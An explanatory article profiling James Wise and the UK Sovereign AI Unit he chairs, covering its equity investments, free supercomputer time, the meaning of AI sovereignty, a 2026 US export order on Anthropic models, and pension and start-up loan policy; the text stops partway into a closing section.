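# James Wise on Sovereign AI and the State as Venture Investor

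## Who is James Wise, and what does he chair?

James Wise is a British venture capitalist and author from Manchester. He is a partner at Balderton Capital, a London firm that invests in young technology companies across Europe. He chairs the Sovereign AI Unit, the UK government body that buys shares in British artificial intelligence companies and gives them time on public supercomputers. The Unit started with about £500 million. Official pages and the press also call it Sovereign AI, SovAI or the Sovereign AI Fund. Computer Weekly (2026) ranked Wise second among the 50 most influential people in UK technology, behind Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and listed him by his government post.

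Wise chairs the Unit while remaining a partner at Balderton, as TechRound reported when the Unit launched in April 2026. Suzanne Ashman, the fund's managing partner, has run it day to day since August 2026.

### Career

Wise studied politics, philosophy and economics at Oxford, according to GIANT Health's conference biography, *James Wise*. Before joining Balderton, he was a consultant at McKinsey & Company and helped launch and run one of the UK's first social venture funds, which invested in businesses that trade for a social purpose. Balderton's profile, *James Wise*, gives no dates for either job.

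Wise joined Balderton in 2013 according to the firm's profile, or in 2012 according to Sifted's May 2026 podcast episode *James Wise on why the Sovereign AI Unit criticism is wrong*. The firm is more likely to be right about its own staff. He became a partner in 2016, according to London Tech Week's *James Wise*, which also lists him as having 15 years' experience as a venture investor. That figure presumably includes the social fund.

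His best-known investments are in four companies that larger foreign ones have since bought. Etsy bought Depop, an app for selling second-hand clothes, and Mollie bought GoCardless, which collects payments directly from bank accounts. Salesforce bought Convergence, a maker of AI agents (software that carries out tasks with little supervision). In May 2026 the German software company SAP bought Prior Labs, an AI lab whose founders Wise had met before the company existed. Ministers set up the Unit partly to make foreign takeovers of British companies rarer.

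Wise had held public roles long before the Unit. He served as a specialist adviser to Parliament in 2011, and Balderton's profile also lists him as a trustee of the think tank Demos and a member of the government's Industrial Development Advisory Board. The board "advises government on large investment projects", according to the UK government's *Appointments to Industrial Development Advisory Board*, and ministers decide. SXSW London's *James Wise* therefore probably overstates his role when it describes him as overseeing large investments in space, energy and data. Still, the work showed him how the state funds companies before he took charge of the Unit, which is meant to do it differently.

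His book *Start-Up Century*, which Bloomsbury published in November 2023, argues that the growth of entrepreneurship and self-employment is a long-run trend. It proposes ways for government to help more people start businesses, including a loan for founders modelled on student loans.

### Venture capital, compute and the AI stack

A venture capital firm raises money from outside investors, such as pension funds and university endowments, and uses it to buy shares in young companies, known as equity stakes. A company that takes a grant keeps all its shares, and a company that takes a loan has to repay it. An equity investor gets nothing back if the company fails and a share of the company's value if it succeeds.

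Suppose a fund invests £10 million in a company that both sides value at £90 million before the investment. The fund now owns a tenth of a £100 million company. If a buyer pays £2 billion for the company some years later, a tenth is worth £200 million, but the company will probably have issued new shares to other investors by then, leaving the fund with a smaller stake. If the company folds, the fund loses its £10 million. Many young companies fold, so a venture fund needs a few very large successes to cover its losses, and it may wait a decade for them. Investors call the early funding rounds "seed" and "Series A", and the later ones "Series B", "Series C" and so on.

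In the Unit's case, the public takes the role a pension fund would have. Boardwave (2026), writing for its members, described the taxpayer as "effectively the limited partner", the trade's term for an outside investor in a fund. The British state already backed venture capital indirectly through the British Business Bank, its economic development bank. That bank typically invests in funds, which then invest in companies, whereas the Unit picks the companies itself, as the law firm Travers Smith explains in *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet*. The government is therefore directly responsible if the Unit chooses badly.

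The Unit's other resource is compute, the processing power that developers need to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), and it is usually measured in GPU hours, where one GPU hour is one chip running for an hour. The Unit offers a company up to a million GPU hours at no charge, according to its website, *Backing British AI Startups*. That would keep 1,000 GPUs busy for about six weeks. The machines belong to the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the UK's publicly funded network of AI supercomputers, which includes Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge.

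Compute is one part of the AI stack, the industry's term for the layers that any AI product depends on. Power stations supply electricity to data centres, which house the chips. Developers use the chips to train and run models, and other companies build applications on the models. A country can be strong in one layer and depend on foreign suppliers for the rest, which is roughly Britain's position. The word "sovereign" in the Unit's name raises the question of how much of the stack Britain needs to own, and Wise's answer is that leverage matters more than self-sufficiency.

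In Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026), the Unit promised to concentrate its money where Britain already has strengths, rather than try to cover every layer of the stack. Its website lists five such areas: computing infrastructure, new kinds of foundation model (large general models that others build on), health and life sciences, scientific discovery, and the testing and assurance of AI systems. Strictly, only the first two are layers of the stack. The others are uses of AI, or services around it, in which the Unit thinks British companies could lead.

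### From plan to launch

The government first set out the idea in the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) established the Unit later that year, with a remit much wider than buying shares. According to the OECD's *UK Sovereign AI Unit* (2026), an entry in its database of national AI policies, the remit includes investment in computing infrastructure, support for data assets, and memoranda of understanding with the American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI.

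On 20 November 2025 the government named Wise chair of the Unit. The announcement was one bullet point in *AI to power national renewal as government announces billions of additional investment*, a long press release issued the week before the Budget. The release also covered a cluster of data centres in South Wales and a promise to buy up to £100 million of British AI chips. In his own statement, Wise called the Unit "a new type of government fund" that would launch the following year. He wanted it to be the first choice for founders building essential parts of Britain's AI infrastructure, and to make "a meaningful return for the British taxpayer". Kanishka Narayan, then the junior minister for AI, repeated the news a day later in *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal* (2025), a letter to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee.

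Both documents give the funding as "almost" £500 million. By January 2026 the official wording was "up to £500 million", and since the launch ministers have said £500 million without a qualifier.

The launch took place on 16 April 2026 at the London headquarters of Wayve, a self-driving car company. IOP's *James Wise*, a biography on an Institute of Physics events site, lists Wayve among Balderton's investments. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, announced that the Unit's first equity investment would go to Callosum, whose software lets different kinds of chip work together as one system. Prima Mente, Cosine, Cursive, Doubleword, Twig Bio and Odyssey would get free time on the AIRR machines. The Unit agreed a right of first refusal with some of those six, so they must offer it the chance to invest in future before they turn to others. The public might then get something back for the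 free computing.

According to the UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, a company that receives investment also gets visa decisions within one working day, ten free visas for research staff from abroad, and help with government data, regulation and early public contracts. A private fund can match the cash, but it doesn't control visas or own a national supercomputer.

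Wise told the audience that evening that the Unit's staff were "venture investors with a mandate" to back national priorities on commercial terms. In reply to critics who expected a slow bureaucracy, he chose one recent deal as an example, in which the team met the founders on a Monday and had decided by Wednesday (Tech.eu, *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”*, 2026).

Reports differ on how much the Unit will invest in a single company. In April, Tech.eu gave a general range of £5 million to £10 million, while Boardwave gave a maximum of £20 million. The Unit's website gives a range of £1 million to £10 million. Even £20 million is small compared with what the large American AI companies raise, so the Unit mostly invests early, when a company is still cheap.

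### Chair and managing partner

Wise was the Unit's public face at its launch. Tech.eu described him as heading it with Joséphine Kant, an investor who had worked at the American start-up accelerator Y Combinator. By August, Kant's title was head of ventures. That month the Unit put Ashman in charge of the fund.

Ashman had been a venture investor for a decade and a general partner at the London firms LocalGlobe and Latitude. Sovereign AI (2026) announced that she would "lead Sovereign AI's £500 million fund" and find founders to back, working alongside Kant. She holds a civil service post. According to Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026), she was selected through a five-stage competition with more than 60 candidates, and ministers took no part in the choice. She stands aside from decisions that touch her own interests, according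 to the same notice.

Wise's role is looser. According to London Tech Week's biography, he supports the Unit "on strategy for critical infrastructure for AI", while his main job remains at Balderton. The hosts of the podcast Anglofuturism called the chairmanship "a tour of duty" when introducing their 2026 interview, *James Wise*. He has also been the Unit's chief advocate, explaining its thinking in podcasts and on his own website, where he posts quarterly updates on its progress. His opinions are therefore easy to mistake for government policy, though the two sometimes differ.

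### Where the Unit sits now

In July 2026, Andy Burnham's new government broke up DSIT, the department that created the Unit, and shared out its work. The trade body techUK and the lobby group Startup Coalition had expected this and objected in an open letter. According to pharmaphorum's *New UK PM shuts down science and tech department*, they warned that splitting up work such as the Sovereign AI Fund "risks slowing momentum and investment". The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, also thought DSIT had been a sensible department because it brought related areas of policy together.

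The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the fact sheet on the break-up, assigns AI strategy, the use of AI in public services and the AI Security Institute (which tests advanced models for dangers) to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government. It does not mention the Sovereign AI Unit. The unit could plausibly have gone to the Cabinet Office, which had the AI brief, or to the enlarged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which had the job of helping innovative companies start and grow, and closer ties to the British Business Bank.

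The Unit's own announcements point to the Cabinet Office. On 3 August, the Cabinet Office led publication of *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026), about the chip designer OLIX, with the business department as a partner. On 11 November, it led publication of *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026), with the business department and the bank as partners. The Cabinet Office and Narayan alone issued the 23 November announcement about the defence company Agon. Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government* (2026) reported that Narayan is now AI minister in both the Cabinet Office and the business department, and attends cabinet.

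Narayan also links the Unit to the Prime Minister's new AI Taskforce, which the government announced on 24 July in *AI to power change at the heart of government*. He leads the Taskforce's work, while Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs it and reports directly to the Prime Minister. The Taskforce's job is to direct the government's AI strategy and spread the use of AI through the public sector, whereas the Unit invests in companies. The announcement puts neither the Unit nor Wise under Vallance, so the two are best understood as separate bodies that share a minister. If the Taskforce sets the strategy, though, the Unit will presumably have to fit its investments to it.

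Wise remained chair after the break-up of DSIT. Some six weeks later, in September 2026, he launched a £100 million scheme for buying services from British AI companies and gave interviews about it as head of the fund. At the autumn Budget the Chancellor added £140 million to the Unit's funding and extended its remit to "Physical and Industrial AI", according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026).

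## What does he mean by AI sovereignty, and how much of it can Britain have?

AI sovereignty usually means a country's power to keep using, shaping and profiting from AI without another state or a company being able to cut it off, but people use the term loosely. According to the American think tank Brookings (2026), it combines strategic, economic and cultural independence, and some of the aims behind it are sensible while others may backfire. Wise, who explained his own definition most fully in his Anglofuturism interview, divides sovereignty into three levels.

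The lowest level of AI sovereignty is resilience, which means nobody can turn off Britain's chips overnight. Wise thinks this takes three or four suppliers, not a chip made entirely in Britain. The second level is economic sovereignty, which means Britain and ordinary British people should get some of the money AI makes. At the highest level, the AI Britain relies on would also come under British law and regulation.

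A country can have one of these without the others. A hospital that runs a free Chinese model on its own servers can't be cut off from it, although no British company profits from the model. A British saver with shares in Nvidia, the American company that dominates AI chips, profits from AI but has no say over whether Nvidia may sell to Britain. So it matters which level people mean when they call a company "sovereign", and Wise gives examples from different levels.

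### The case against owning every layer

Wise wants Britain to adopt the best tools available anywhere in the world and contribute to them. He rejects the view, held by some supporters of sovereign AI, that each country should own the entire AI stack. In a statement quoted in *Why I'm all in on a UK sovereign inference stack* (Fleetwood, 2026), he called owning everything "from electron to token" technologically untenable and an economic and cultural dead end, and he also rejected a pause in AI development. (A token is the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at each step.)

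In the interview he supported this by saying that producing a single token with one of OpenAI's GPT models draws on a supply chain of something like 35 countries. The hosts' summary gives no source for the figure, which depends on how far back along the chain one counts. But the general point is sound. An advanced AI chip may combine an American design with Korean memory, and the Taiwanese factory that makes it uses Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals.

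The Dutch machines come from ASML, the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment for printing the finest patterns on chips. Wise said the Americans and the Chinese are spending without limit just to copy it. He also said the quartz comes from one mine in North Carolina, which is a slight exaggeration. Manufacturers melt silicon in crucibles of extremely pure quartz, most of which comes from around Spruce Pine. Two companies mine it there, and there are smaller sources elsewhere. When Hurricane Helene stopped work at Spruce Pine in 2024, chip factories around the world kept running.

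His British example is Arm, the Cambridge company whose processor designs are in almost every smartphone. Arm is the best in the world at what it does, but it relies on other companies' factories to make the chips. Wise said that doing the whole job in Britain would be "beyond a Manhattan project".

Few people in the debate disagree with him about this. The Tony Blair Institute argues that no country can be fully sovereign in AI, and that trying to control all the infrastructure could leave it weaker. Joséphine Kant, the Unit's head of ventures, described AI technologies as "the most globally interdependent object that humanity might have ever created", according to FII Institute's *The Future of AI Is Built, Not Owned* (2026).

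In 2024 the Conservative peer Lord Sarfraz drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. In PoliticsHome's *Sovereign AI is a distraction*, he pointed to global supply chains, talent and data, and argued that Britain should drop the idea of sovereign AI and concentrate on data security and international agreements. Interdependence is a good argument against building everything at home, but it doesn't show that a sovereign AI fund is worth having. Wise relies on leverage to make that case.

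### Leverage instead of self-sufficiency

Wise's short definition of sovereignty is "having enough power to mean no one can turn you off". That power comes from being needed. If American AI companies depend on something that only a British company makes, the US government would risk hurting its own industry by cutting Britain off, so it would probably hesitate.

Sovereign AI takes a similar position in its strategy paper of May 2026. It calls its focus on a few fields a "sovereign edge", as opposed to a "sovereign wall" around the whole industry, and wants more British companies to become indispensable. But Wise starts with the danger of being cut off, whereas the paper is mostly about helping founders grow global companies from Britain, which belongs to his second level. Little of the paper covers what would happen if a foreign supplier withdrew.

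Ministers use the same language. In *Sovereign AI Fund*, a written answer to Parliament on 8 June 2026, Narayan (2026) said that the fund did not seek total self-sufficiency and aimed to increase Britain's "resilience, choice and influence". Oliver Ilott, a senior official, said that week that he wanted Britain to be the easiest country in which to deploy overseas models.

Even strong leverage has limits. ASML is very hard to replace, yet under pressure from Washington the Dutch government has stopped it from selling its most advanced machines to China. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a June 2026 workshop, also calls leverage a potentially "depreciating asset", because a country may be able to use it only once before its customers find another supplier. A threat to withhold a British component would therefore work best if Britain never had to carry it out.

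### Free time on public supercomputers

The Unit hopes to create some of this leverage by offering each company up to a million free GPU hours. Hazell (2026), who works for the centre that runs Isambard-AI, says in *UK Sovereign AI* that the machine has about 5,400 Nvidia superchips with one GPU each. A full award would therefore occupy the whole machine for just under eight days, or about 2% of a year.

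This is a lot of computing for a young company, but a small fraction of what a leading AI lab uses. The Chinese lab DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million GPU hours to train its V3 model in 2024, excluding earlier experiments, and leading models now take far more. A company with a million hours can train a specialised model or test a new method, but it can't build a model that matches the largest general ones.

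Most of the first six recipients are doing specialised work of this kind. Prima Mente is building models of biology to study brain diseases such as Alzheimer's, and Twig Bio is building a model to design microbes for manufacturing. Odyssey works on world models, which learn from sights and sounds as well as words. Cursive, founded by former DeepMind researchers, is developing AI agents that keep learning as people use them.

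The other two have more to do with resilience. Cosine trains coding models for defence and regulated industries, and these can run entirely inside a customer's own systems. Doubleword sells software for running models cheaply, including on machines the customer controls. Hazell reports that Doubleword runs models on Isambard-AI for 90–95% less than other leading providers charge, though his centre has an interest in favourable reports about its own machine.

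To qualify, a company has to do substantial AI research and development in the UK. The Unit then judges its strategic relevance, technical quality, growth prospects and need for computing power, according to Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*, which lists the round as closed. The published criteria do not include British ownership.

The right of first refusal that the UK government announced for some of the six gives the public only limited protection. The Unit would still have to pay for its shares, and the right to invest doesn't by itself let the Unit stop a foreign company from buying the business.

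### What happened when America cut off a model

On 12 June 2026, four days after Narayan's answer, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before supplying its Fable and Mythos models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. The US government had never before extended export controls to AI models in this way, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had released Fable 5, the leading model on the market, days earlier.

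The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. In response, Anthropic turned off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer, including Americans, presumably because it could not quickly check everyone's nationality. It called the order a misunderstanding. The Stack reported that, according to the company, officials had given it only verbal evidence of a possible "jailbreak", a way to get round a model's safeguards. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

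Downing Street spent the weekend asking the White House to exempt Britain. A source told the press there was "zero chance" of an exemption, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. American officials indicated they were more likely to relax the rules for everyone than for particular allies, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*.

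They eventually relaxed the rules for everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks and run infrastructure, and that on 30 June it lifted the controls and Anthropic brought Fable 5 back worldwide. The restrictions had lasted 18 days. The European Union had no more influence than Britain. It lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic offered it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

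Wise doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the order, but he said in the interview that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, "is not going to turn the chips off". Wise is probably right about Huang, but the decision may not be Huang's to make. Anthropic didn't want to turn its models off either, and its government gave it little choice.

### Would more suppliers have helped?

Having three or four chip suppliers would have made no difference in June, because the chips in British data centres kept working and customers lost a model that ran on other people's computers. Wise's fear of a sudden switch-off fits models better than chips, since customers can lose access to an online model in an evening. If Nvidia stopped selling to Britain tomorrow, Britain would still have Isambard-AI, and the shortage would build up over months and years as the machines aged.

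His rule could apply to models too. A British company that had built its product on Fable 5 could switch to Opus 4.8, or to a model from OpenAI or Google, and lose some quality and time. But all of these models come from American companies, and the US government could restrict them together, so having several suppliers would not protect the company against that.

Britain's public supercomputers have the same weakness. Isambard-AI uses Nvidia chips and Cambridge's new machine, Zenith, uses AMD chips, so both suppliers are American. The Unit has since backed the British chip designers OLIX and Fractile. It backed Fractile in November with the British Business Bank, the Cabinet Office announced. The two companies' chips could give Britain more choice, although foreign factories will presumably have to make them, as they do for Arm's customers.

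A model that Britain can keep would be better protection against another cut-off like June's. Developers of open models publish the trained model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. Nick Clegg, the former deputy prime minister, recommended open models two months before the cut-off. In City AM's *UK is of ‘marginal relevance’*, he said the best ones were all Chinese and that he would not be squeamish about using them, since they need no connection to a foreign server. He sits on the board of Nscale, a data centre company that would benefit if more people ran models in Britain.

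Clegg also called the British debate "slightly dishonest", given how little the country matters in the contest between America and China, and said that nobody trains a large language model in the UK. Cosine, however, is training a coding model called Lumen Sovereign on British public computing, with advice from BT, Lloyds, BAE Systems and others. It planned to deliver the model in late 2026.

George Williamson, the new head of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, wants something similar. Stan (2026) reported in *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off* that Williamson thinks Britain should have some AI it can use without anyone's permission. He suggested that the institute could build smaller, nationally owned models without trying to copy the leading labs.

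This would probably be enough for most purposes. A bank can summarise documents with last year's best model. The Stanford memo distinguishes uses like this, where "good enough" AI will do, from the few that need the most capable models. Cyber defence may well need them, since a defender with an older model could face an attacker with a newer one. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as its strongest cybersecurity model, so the June order restricted access where a substitute was hardest to find.

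### The argument for a far larger effort

The June order also raises a problem for leverage. Washington was concerned about domestic cybersecurity and, according to Leicht (2026) in *The Moonshot*, didn't seriously consider the effect on its allies. British users regained access to Fable 5 because everyone did. Leverage can deter a government from deliberately hurting Britain, but it is much less useful when that government isn't thinking about Britain.

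Leicht estimates that it would cost America's allies about $500 billion over four years, several hundred times the Unit's budget, to have a leading model of their own. More than half would go on roughly 3 million advanced chips and the data centres to hold them. Those chips would use a million GPU hours, the most the Unit gives a company, in 20 minutes. No single country could afford the project, so he proposes a coalition starting with the EU, Canada and Australia. He doubts that Britain would join, because it has too much to lose in Washington.

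Anything less, in Leicht's view, is "sovereignty theatre". But he says this follows only if the best models give their owners a decisive advantage and the United States can't be relied on to share them. If either is false, a country can manage with slightly weaker models or with agreements on access. He still thinks leverage and access deals offer the best outcome, and he invites sceptical readers to treat his plan as proof that the alternative is unrealistic.

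The June order is good evidence that American supply is unreliable. It is much weaker evidence about the advantage of having the best model, because 18 days was too short to show how much damage a lasting cut-off would do. Other countries may still act before they know. Researchers at the University of Surrey compare the situation to satellite navigation, where the possibility of America withholding GPS was enough to make Europe pay for its own system, Galileo.

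Wise's approach is reasonable if good models stay widely available and American restrictions are brief. If the leading models pull far ahead and Washington keeps them for itself, a few successful British companies won't make up for losing access to them. The Unit has little influence over which of these happens, and Britain would need allies for anything on Leicht's scale.

### American-owned companies and the sale of DeepMind

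Another objection concerns who owns the companies that the Unit supports. In July 2026 the campaign organisation The New Contract published the government's replies to its freedom of information requests. Darling, a member of the organisation, wrote in the New Statesman article *Who owns the future?* that more than one in three of the companies the fund had backed were American-owned. By early June the Unit had announced three equity investments and six awards of computing time, so on that count at least four of the nine companies would be American-owned.

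The article doesn't name the companies or say what it counts as "US-owned". Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to discover drugs, belongs to the same American group as Google. A start-up with British founders and staff may have an American parent company on paper, because American investors often prefer one. Both could count as US-owned, but the start-up is much closer to what most people would call a British company.

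More seriously, Darling also reports that the government attached no conditions to its support, which he says leaves it "helpless" to stop a company from moving abroad or selling itself to a technology giant. That is a little overstated, because a 2021 law lets ministers block some takeovers of AI companies on national security grounds. But they have no similar power to stop a company from hiring its next hundred engineers in California.

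Wise's comments on DeepMind, the London AI lab that Google bought in 2014, suggest that where the work happens matters more for sovereignty than whether the owner is American. He doesn't think the sale was simply a loss, though many people in British technology regard it as the country's great missed opportunity. The team stayed in London and paid income tax there, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent billions building up the lab in Britain. The Unit also puts location ahead of ownership when it chooses companies for computing time.

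This defence is fair but incomplete at the second of his levels. Britain kept the jobs, the skills and some of the tax, but the increase in DeepMind's value went to Alphabet's shareholders. Arm is a similar case. The Unit's strategy paper cites it alongside DeepMind as a British success, but Japan's SoftBank bought it in 2016 and still owns most of it.

The defence fails at the other two levels. Alphabet has to obey American export orders, just as Anthropic did. An order like the one in June could therefore cut British customers off from a model that people in London helped build.

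## Why does he want the state to invest like a venture fund?

Wise thinks many British technology companies end up with foreign owners because they can't raise enough money at home. He told Anglofuturism that Britain is good at starting companies, but that its venture capital industry "feeds promising companies to the US". UK pension funds have largely stopped buying shares, and the London Stock Exchange has weakened, so the best companies list abroad. Arm, for instance, chose New York when it returned to the stock market in 2023.

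Wise measures the gap by a recent funding round in which Anthropic raised $65 billion. He said that no institution in Britain, and barely any in Europe, could write that cheque. This is a little unfair, since many investors share a round of that size. But $65 billion is about £50 billion, well over half the total assets of the Universities Superannuation Scheme, Britain's largest private pension fund.

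Younger companies can raise money more easily. British AI start-ups raised £6 billion in venture capital in 2025 and more than £3 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to government figures in Computer Weekly's *UK government's £500m sovereign AI fund bids to commercialise research* (2026). The shortage therefore mostly affects companies that already have a product and need hundreds of millions of pounds to expand.

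### The pension charge cap

Wise blames a well-meaning limit on fees for keeping savers' money out of venture capital. Since April 2015, workplace pension schemes have been allowed to charge at most 0.75% a year on savings in their default funds, where money goes if a saver makes no choice. Venture funds typically charge about 2% a year and keep a fifth of the profits. Wise complains that the cap treats a decade of helping to build a company the same as a hedge fund pressing a button to buy a share.

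Wise gives the example of two pension funds, one for coal miners and one for supermarket workers, that put 1% or 2% into one of his early funds before they wound down. That fund held shares in Revolut, GoCardless and Depop. By his account, the investment left the members thousands of pounds better off, maybe tens of thousands. Since then, Canadian, Danish and American savers have shared in Britain's successes, but very few British savers have.

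The lower figure is plausible, but the higher one is unlikely. If a member had £100,000 in the pension fund, with 2% of it in venture capital, that £2,000 would have to grow sixfold to leave the member £10,000 better off. Few venture funds even triple their investors' money.

The miners are also an awkward example, because the cap doesn't apply to schemes like theirs. It covers defined contribution schemes, in which each saver builds up a pot and bears the investment risk. The coal industry's main schemes are defined benefit, which means they promise a pension based on pay and years of work. Defined benefit schemes moved from shares into bonds because most had closed to new members and needed a reliable income to pay pensions, and because new accounting rules made any shortfall show up in the employer's accounts. Most of the fall in British pension funds' shareholdings came before the cap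 existed.

The cap matters for defined contribution schemes, though less than Wise suggests. Suppose a default fund charges 0.4% and puts 5% of its money into venture funds that charge 2% a year. This raises the total charge by only 0.1 percentage points, to 0.5%. The venture funds' share of the profits is harder to fit under the cap. If the venture holdings rose by 50% in a year, the funds' one-fifth share of that profit would cost savers another 0.5 points and push the scheme over the cap.

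The government fixed this particular problem in April 2023, when it let schemes leave performance fees out of the cap under certain conditions. In May 2025, 17 pension providers pledged to put at least 10% of their main default funds into private markets by 2030, half of it in Britain. Private markets include property and infrastructure, so venture capital may get only a small part of the money.

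Money has moved slowly since the cap was loosened in 2023, which suggests the cap wasn't the main obstacle. Employers often choose a pension scheme on price, so a scheme with higher fees can lose business even when the law allows those fees. Wise is right that the rules discouraged venture investment, but loosening them further probably wouldn't bring British savers back on its own. He also has an interest in this, since firms like Balderton raise money from pension funds.

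### A loan to start a company

Wise also wants more people to start companies. He told Anglofuturism that post-war Britain offered two respectable careers, in the state or in a large company, and that everything from student debt to mortgage lending still favours people with a salary. In *Start-Up Century*, he proposes that the state lend people about £50,000 to start a company, as an alternative to a student loan. The loan would be no-recourse, so the state couldn't pursue the founder's savings or home if the company failed.

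He argues that the state already lends at high risk, because half of all student loans are never fully repaid. Official forecasts for England roughly support him. The Department for Education expected 27% of the full-time undergraduates who started in 2022/23 to repay in full, and more than half of those who started a year later on stricter terms. But a graduate who repays £45,000 of a £50,000 debt has still not repaid in full, so the share of money the state loses is much smaller than the share of loans not fully repaid.

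Wise says that his loan "is venture capital", but a venture fund covers its losses by owning part of the companies that succeed, and a loan gives the state no such stake. If the state lent £50,000 each to 100 founders and 60 of them failed, the other 40 would have to repay £125,000 each for the state to break even. The student loan system limits its losses differently, by having graduates repay out of their later wages whatever they did with the degree. Founders could do the same, but then they might still be paying for a failed company 20 years later, and the loan would hardly be no-recourse.

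Britain already has a more cautious scheme, the British Business Bank's Start Up Loans programme, which lends a founder up to £25,000 as a personal loan that must be repaid even if the business folds. Wise's version would help people who can't take that risk. It would also attract more weak ideas, because founders would have less to lose, so the state would need a good way to choose between applicants.

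### Shares instead of grants

The Unit doesn't make loans of this kind, but Wise similarly argues that if the state takes risks on companies, it should share in the gains. In February 2026 he wrote on his website that the Unit was "not a grant-making institution", as Computer Weekly reported. He pointed out that two public funders, Innovate UK and Aria, already support research and development, and said that the taxpayer "should be rewarded for taking a risk".

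The Unit therefore buys shares at the price a private investor would pay. It leads some funding rounds and joins others, according to Tech.eu. The conflicting reports of its largest cheque may come from its own website, where the page gives a maximum of £10 million but the summary for search engines gives £20 million.

An invented example shows why Wise prefers shares to grants. Suppose the Unit buys 20 stakes at £10 million each, spending £200 million. Twelve companies fail and return nothing. Seven return what the Unit paid, a total of £70 million, and one returns 30 times its cost, or £300 million. The Unit ends up with £370 million. If the state had given the companies grants instead, it would have got back only taxes, which it would collect in either case.

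The result depends almost entirely on the one big success. If that company returned ten times its cost instead of 30, the Unit would get back £170 million and lose money. Even £370 million would be a return of only about 6% a year if it took ten years to arrive, and the Unit has to pay its staff out of that. A government that borrows at 4% or 5% would make little.

Ministers will judge the Unit on more than profit. Narayan told Parliament in May 2026 that the measures would include how well the Unit grows important AI companies and keeps them in Britain, how much private money it attracts, and whether it strengthens the wider industry. A fund could do well on all of these and still lose money, so Wise's promise of a return for the taxpayer is stricter than the minister's test.

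### How far the £500 million goes

Official descriptions don't make clear how much of the £500 million is for buying shares. At the launch, the UK government described £282 million of support for research and development as part of Sovereign AI's offer. If this comes out of the £500 million, about £218 million is left, enough for roughly 20 stakes of £10 million. Boardwave treats the £282 million as separate from the fund and estimates that the Unit will back about 25 companies, dividing the whole £500 million into cheques of £20 million. Both company counts are probably too high if the Unit holds some money back to reinvest in its best companies, as venture funds usually do.

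The Unit has other costs. Its advertisement for a managing partner mentioned a "multi-million pound operating budget". Before the fund opened, the Unit had put £8 million into OpenBind, a drug discovery consortium, according to Narayan (2025), in *Sovereign AI Unit*.

The size of the increase at the autumn Budget is also uncertain. The Cabinet Office's figure is £140 million, but HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £60 million, and Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) reported the same amount on the day. The £140 million may include money for something other than shares.

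### The investments so far

By the end of November 2026 the Unit had bought shares in at least nine companies. The government has published details of some of the deals, including the one with Potential Sciences (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup*, 2026).

| Company | Announced | What it does | Funding and other investors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Callosum | 16 April 2026 | Software that makes different chips work together | Unit's stake undisclosed | Tech.eu |
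| Isomorphic Labs | By May 2026 | Drug discovery | Not given | Sifted |
| Ineffable Intelligence | By May 2026 | AI lab founded by David Silver, formerly of DeepMind | Not given | Sifted |
| OLIX | 3 August 2026 | AI chips | Raised $220 million earlier in the year | Cabinet Office |
| Potential Sciences | 5 November 2026 | AI models of chemistry, based on the laws of physics | At least £10 million; Nauta Capital, Twin Path Ventures and others | Cabinet Office |
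| Fractile | 11 November 2026 | AI chips | Over £500 million; British Business Bank, CapitalG, Lightspeed, Redpoint and others | Cabinet Office |
| Agon | 23 November 2026 | Simulated battlefields for training and testing defence AI | $70 million; National Security Strategic Investment Fund, Northzone, Lakestar, Lux Capital and others | Cabinet Office |

The other two are CuspAI, which uses AI to design new materials, and the start-up Augur.

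The sums in the table are what each company raised from all its investors. The government hasn't disclosed how much it put into Agon, as Wraight (2026) noted in *Sovereign AI Fund and NSSIF make first joint deal*, or into Callosum. Private funds often don't disclose such figures either, but without them taxpayers can't tell what share of these companies they own, and in ten years they will struggle to judge whether the Unit paid a sensible price.

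Some of the deals are also unlike the cheap early stakes in the example above. Fractile's funding round valued it at more than £5 billion, so £10 million buys at most 0.2% of the company. For that stake to return 30 times the money, Fractile would have to be worth £150 billion, a value only a handful of companies on the London Stock Exchange exceed. Agon was valued at $450 million, so £10 million would buy about 3%, and the company has much more room to grow. The Unit may have good strategic reasons to support a British chip designer, but a stake in Fractile is unlikely to make up for many failed investments.

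### Should the state do this, and is it doing enough?

Wise told Anglofuturism that some critics of the Unit think the state should stay out of venture capital entirely, while others think £500 million is far too small to matter. He considers both criticisms partly fair.

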